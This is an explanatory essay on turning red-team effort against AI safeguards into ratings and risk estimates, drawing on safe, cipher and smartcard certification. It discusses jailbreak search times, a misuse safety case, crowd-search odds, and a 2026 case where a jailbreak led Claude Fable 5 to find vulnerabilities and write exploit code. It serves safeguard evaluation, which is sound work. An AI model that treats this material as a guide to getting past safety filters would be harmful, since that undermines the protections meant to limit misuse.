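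Later records can also test the logarithmic curve. Under that curve, if the tools only speed up the old kind of search and then stop improving, the example's 66 reports fall to 43 in the second year and 32 in the third. If the tools keep improving or find new kinds of vulnerability, reports could stay high or keep rising. Google's monthly count of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to a new peak of 10,740 in August.

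### Consequences for timed attacks on AI models

Attackers of AI models are also getting better tools, so the hours needed to break a model can fall even if the model doesn't change. Open-weight models are most like old software in this respect. The developer of a closed model can add new safeguards after each attack, so a later test measures the combined effect of better attackers and better defences.

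A model of jailbreak times could forecast well enough to pass a u-plot test, as the Musa-Okumoto model did on OpenBSD, and still become inaccurate as soon as someone releases a better automated attacker.

An evaluator who publishes a time of 7 hours should therefore state when the search took place and which tools the attackers used. Repeating the search on an unchanged copy of the model a year later would directly measure how much the tools had improved.

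## From attack effort to a rating and a risk estimate

A figure such as "7 hours" is of little use to a buyer or regulator until someone has specified who searched, what tools they used and what result they achieved. People who certify safes, ciphers and smartcards had to settle these questions before turning attack effort into a rating. AI developers and governments are now trying to do the same for jailbreaks.

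### Minutes to open a safe

The US testing company UL certifies burglary-resistant safes under the UL 687 standard. A TL-15 safe must withstand two skilled testers with a fixed list of tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of at least 6 square inches. UL (2009) lists higher classes, whose tests add cutting torches and explosives and last up to 60 minutes.

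The clock measures *net working time*, so it runs only while a tool is touching the safe. The retailer Safe and Vault Store points out that a real burglary takes far longer because burglars stop, start and change tools. The testers also have the maker's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand, so most of their learning is not timed. In the Chalmers experiment, by contrast, only some students counted their planning time.

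Even with such strict rules, a TL-30 safe is not simply twice as strong as a TL-15, because testers also get power saws and abrasive cutting wheels for the longer test.

The European standard EN 1143-1 deals with this by weighting the tools. Each tool has a coefficient for every minute of use and a fixed value for being used at all:

resistance = sum of (minutes × coefficient) + sum of fixed values

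Six minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 5 and a fixed value of 10 would count as 40 units. Two quite different attacks can then be compared on one scale, and the safe's grade depends on the lowest total the testers achieve.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems*, which covers buildings, defines a threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. These change fairly slowly for steel doors, which helps a rating stay meaningful for years.

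### Bits of security and the fall of SIKE

Cryptographers rate a cipher by how much computation the best known attack needs. A cipher has *n bits of security* if that attack takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. A billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

This unit is steadier than an hour of a person's time, because an operation is the same whoever runs it. Faster computers shorten every attack, but at a rate that cryptographers can allow for. The main weakness is that the rating is based on the best known attack, so it would be too high if someone found a much better method.

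SIKE, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers, lost its rating in this way. In early July 2022, NIST picked it as one of four candidates for further study. Its designers intended the smallest version to be as hard to break as a 128-bit key. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for this version in about an hour on a single processor core. An hour at a billion operations a second is about 2^42 operations, so the rating had been too high by a factor of about 2^86.

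The attack built on a theorem from 1997, and the mathematical problem behind SIKE had been public since 2011. Researchers had studied the problem for eleven years without finding the weakness, and no amount of computation spent on the older attacks would have revealed it. As with KataGo, the measured effort was correct for the known attacks but became irrelevant once someone found a better one.

### Points for attacking a smartcard

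Certifiers of bank cards and similar chips score several kinds of effort at once. They use the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for certifying security products, with extra rules for smartcards. A draft update from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out these extra rules (*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, 2025). Slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) show that evaluators still use this method.

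An evaluator scores every attack twice, once for finding it and showing that it works, and once for repeating it on another card, assuming the attacker has a full set of instructions. The table shows the scores for a made-up attack that extracts a secret key.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 3 | Five hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
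| Knowledge of the card | Shared under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Cards needed | 20 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, €150,000 | 3 | Specialised, €150,000 | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 9 |

The attack scores 23 points. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate" and 31 or more "high". If this is the easiest attack the evaluator can find, the card resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential.

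The points grow much more slowly than the effort. Increasing the search time from under an hour to nearly a month adds only three points. Adding points is therefore rather like multiplying effort, and a small error in the hours seldom changes the result.

Several rules keep scores comparable between laboratories. Testing a new chip should take about three person-months. Equipment counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000 and as specialised if it costs up to €200,000, and experts revise the equipment lists as prices fall. Evaluators may estimate how long an unfinished attack would take, but they must base the estimate on measurements, not intuition or lucky successes. The developer can challenge the score, and a certification body settles any disagreement.

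The rules also deal with two problems that distort measurements of how long it takes to attack AI models. The first is that attackers make progress. Certification bodies set a date after which the work of inventing a new type of attack no longer counts. If a proficient person could find the attack above within a week after that date, its score falls from 23 to 19 and the card's rating drops to basic, even though the card hasn't changed.

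The second is the help testers receive. Evaluators sometimes work on special cards with some protections switched off. They calculate one score for an attacker without such a card and another for the attack they actually carried out. The second score includes up to nine points for how hard the special card is to obtain. In most cases the lower score counts. UK AISI's testers had comparable help, since they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model, but the published hours are not adjusted for it.

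Under the smartcard points system, a jailbreak that is easy to repeat gets a low total even if it took months to find. Suppose an expert with an ordinary computer and public information finds a universal jailbreak in 7 hours. Finding it scores 7 points, and repeating it adds only 2, because anyone with a computer can do so within minutes. The total of 9 is too low for any rating, and it would still be only 14 if the search had taken more than four months. The tables suit cards, where each repetition needs a new card and often a laboratory, so they are unsuitable for chatbots as they stand. But they give a reason to publish the effort needed to repeat a jailbreak alongside the effort needed to find it.

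### When two figures for effort are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities they estimate are comparable. They give the example of a medical trial that compares survival after three years on one treatment with survival after two years on another. A larger sample would make both figures more precise without making the comparison any better. The measurements must also be valid, meaning that the test requests and the judge reflect what the evaluator set out to measure.

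To define the quantity, they ask evaluators to state what counts as success, what distribution of requests the attacker's goals come from, and what resources and information the attacker has. Evaluators can define effort the same way, for example as the median number of hours that a member of a specified group of attackers, with specified tools and access, would need to achieve a specified result on a specified kind of request. Three of the best-known figures for AI systems measure different things.

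| Figure | Who searched | What ended the search | How the figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Redwood's contractors | One undetected injury in a story | Total time divided by many successes |
| Over 7 hours | A UK AISI expert | A universal jailbreak for biological misuse | One search |
| 3,700 hours | 339 members of the public | A universal jailbreak on eight chemical-weapons questions | Total time divided by one success |

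The figures 3,700 and 7 come from different attackers, goals and methods of averaging, so their ratio, about 530, does not measure how much stronger one system was than the other.

Bad test requests can do more damage to a measure of effort than to a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published test and judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Suppose one request in a list of 100 is harmless. Counting compliance with it as a failure raises the success rate by at most one percentage point, but if attackers may choose where to start, it can cut the time to first failure from hours to a minute.

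The definition of failure must be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an evaluator could precisely define a failure as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". They exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. One jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, even if the evaluator recorded the search badly.

Some published results already meet part of this standard. Gray Swan defines its main safeguard measure as the chance of a break within one attempt and reports it for 54 models. Nothing similar exists yet for expert hours.

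### From red-team hours to expected harm

A rating ranks systems, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out how a developer could use red-team hours to estimate this harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

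The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests each red teamer has gotten answered against the time they spent getting past the safeguards. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

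Next, experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time invested, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it. Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests per day and needs an extra E(r) days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

where p_open(t) and p_safe(t) are the chances of success after t days with the unprotected and the protected assistant. The novice makes the same progress as before, only later. With a attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and f(t) the distribution of how long novices keep trying, the expected damage per year is

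aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Subtracting the damage expected without any assistant gives the *uplift*, the risk the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, which seems to be a slip.)

Suppose, for example, that novices make ten attempts a year, of which eight last 30 days and two last 120. Without safeguards, a novice gets answers to four requests a day. The safeguards add three quarters of a day to each request, so the novice gets only one answer a day. A novice then makes as much progress in 120 days as in 30 days with the unprotected assistant, and as much in 30 days as in 7.5.

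| Situation | Success in 30 days | Success in 120 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.048 |

The protected assistant adds 0.02 successes a year, and the unprotected one adds 0.53. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the safeguards would cut the added damage from $532 million a year to $20 million.

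This is the most complete published method for estimating risk from attack effort, but the red team supplies only E(r). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the novices' persistence and both success curves. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### What the safety case assumes

Clymer and colleagues consider attackers who are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but believe that developers can choose numbers cautious enough to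 compensate.

The red teamers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. They should be more skilled on average than novices, have equal or better resources, and earn large bonuses for succeeding. They should not own shares in the developer, since a successful attack might delay a release. They may fulfil the easiest requests first, which a real attacker with a plan could not do.

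Testing continues after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks. The red team watches social media and black markets, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects.

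A month would be far too slow if the attacker needs only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. The smartcard rules make the same distinction. An attack that takes a week is of no practical use if the bank cancels a lost card's keys within days, but when the card holds a key for the whole system, even a year-long attack may still be worthwhile.

### Ten thousand people searching for an hour

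An average search time describes the effort of one attacker, or of several whose hours add up. The owner of a public chatbot faces a crowd. If n people each search for h hours and a find takes m hours on average, the constant-hazard model gives

expected finds = nh/m

P(at least one find) = 1 − exp(−nh/m)

Anthropic's public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If that is the average time needed to find one, someone who tries for an hour has a 0.03% chance of success. But 10,000 people who each try for an hour can expect to find 2.7 in total, and have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If they all search at the same time, they would find the first after about 22 minutes on average.

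If one person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes or sells it, others can copy it. In the invented example above, this reduces E(r) almost to zero for every novice, and the added risk returns to 0.53 successes a year. The red team's curve then no longer applies, because it describes people who have to find their own way past the safeguards.

To keep the chance of any find below 5%, the average would have to exceed 195,000 hours, or almost a century of one person's working time. That would be very hard to show, because supporting it with 95% confidence takes about 580,000 hours without a find.

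The 93% is uncertain because it rests on a single success, which is compatible with averages from about 660 to 146,000 hours. At the upper end, the crowd's chance of success is only 7%. The number of experts in the crowd may also matter much more than its total size.

### Bans, repairs and other models

Developers can reply that searching openly for failures in a real product is harder than searching in a test. Bans interrupt the search, monitoring reveals successful attacks, and repairs shorten the time those attacks work. All of these increase the effort required, but by amounts that depend on the attacker.

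Suppose the developer bans anyone who has searched for half an hour. A single attacker who needs 3,700 hours would go through 7,400 accounts, which could well be prohibitive. The crowd loses only half its hours, so even if nobody opens a second account, it can still expect 1.35 finds and has a 74% chance of at least one. Bans therefore hinder persistent individuals much more than large numbers of casual attackers.

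Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. The testers cannot use illegal methods, such as stolen identities, so experts have to estimate the cost of those.

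Quick repairs help most against long projects. If the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day and a novice can use only four answers a day, a project that needs 120 answers takes 30 successive jailbreaks. If each jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find, a lone attacker would need 111,000 hours. But a crowd that put in 10,000 hours a day would find 2.7 new jailbreaks daily, assuming each repair left the next one equally hard to find. The developer also has to learn about a jailbreak before blocking it, so the hypothetical developer in the safety case pays for reports and buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to what a novice could afford.

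A more awkward objection is that attackers can switch to whichever model is cheapest to break and good enough for the task. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two leading models resisted its attacks, while two others failed for under $300 each. Making the strongest model ten times harder to break would not have raised attackers' costs for any task that the weaker two could do. It would still have protected the tasks that only the strongest model could do, which most justify expensive safeguards.

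An assistant's uplift also depends on which other models are available. If a novice could get the same help from a poorly protected rival model, the assistant adds little risk even when its own safeguards fail. Each developer could then show that its model adds almost no risk, even though the models together add a great deal. A government concerned with total risk would need to compare the present situation with one in which no such assistant is available.

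### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading AI model after a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

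Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak got through only requests in the filters' safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution, and did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities. In an earlier statement, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

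Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases. OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request.

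Neither account states how many Amazon researchers took part or how long they searched. Without this information, outsiders could not tell whether the flaw they found was rare or one of many. Finding a flaw after an hour would suggest that more would soon be found, while finding one after 500 hours would be compatible with strong safeguards.

The number of hours needed to find the jailbreak might still have made little difference to the decision. If each find took 500 hours on average and 10,000 people each searched for an hour, they would make about 20 finds, so somebody was likely to discover the method either way. The harm it could do mattered more. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in its assessment of that harm, although others can check its comparison with weaker models. A government that believed the jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level abilities had a reason to act without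 waiting for measurements.

### Scales for the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Software engineers already have one for vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic's draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

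A jailbreak gets points on four criteria. *Capability gain* is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and *breadth* is how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two criteria concern effort. *Ease of weaponization* covers the work and skill needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack, and *discoverability* covers how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. These two correspond roughly to the smartcard scores for repeating an attack and for finding it. The total number of points sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

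A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell that month would have been rated severe, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the vulnerability. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak in that report would also score at or near zero. The rule is sensible in itself, but it comes from the company whose model the government had just restricted, and it makes a jailbreak's severity depend on how well other developers protect their models.

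Discoverability combines how hard a method is to find with whether its finder keeps it secret, and these would be better scored separately. A method scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. But a secret can leak within hours, while anyone starting from nothing would still need the months of work. The smartcard rules avoid this problem by assuming that the finder shares full instructions with everyone.

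The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system. This system grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Assessors who use either scale could also record how many hours of searching each jailbreak took to find, including failed searches. With enough records, they could check whether the jailbreaks they scored as hard to discover took other people longer to find.
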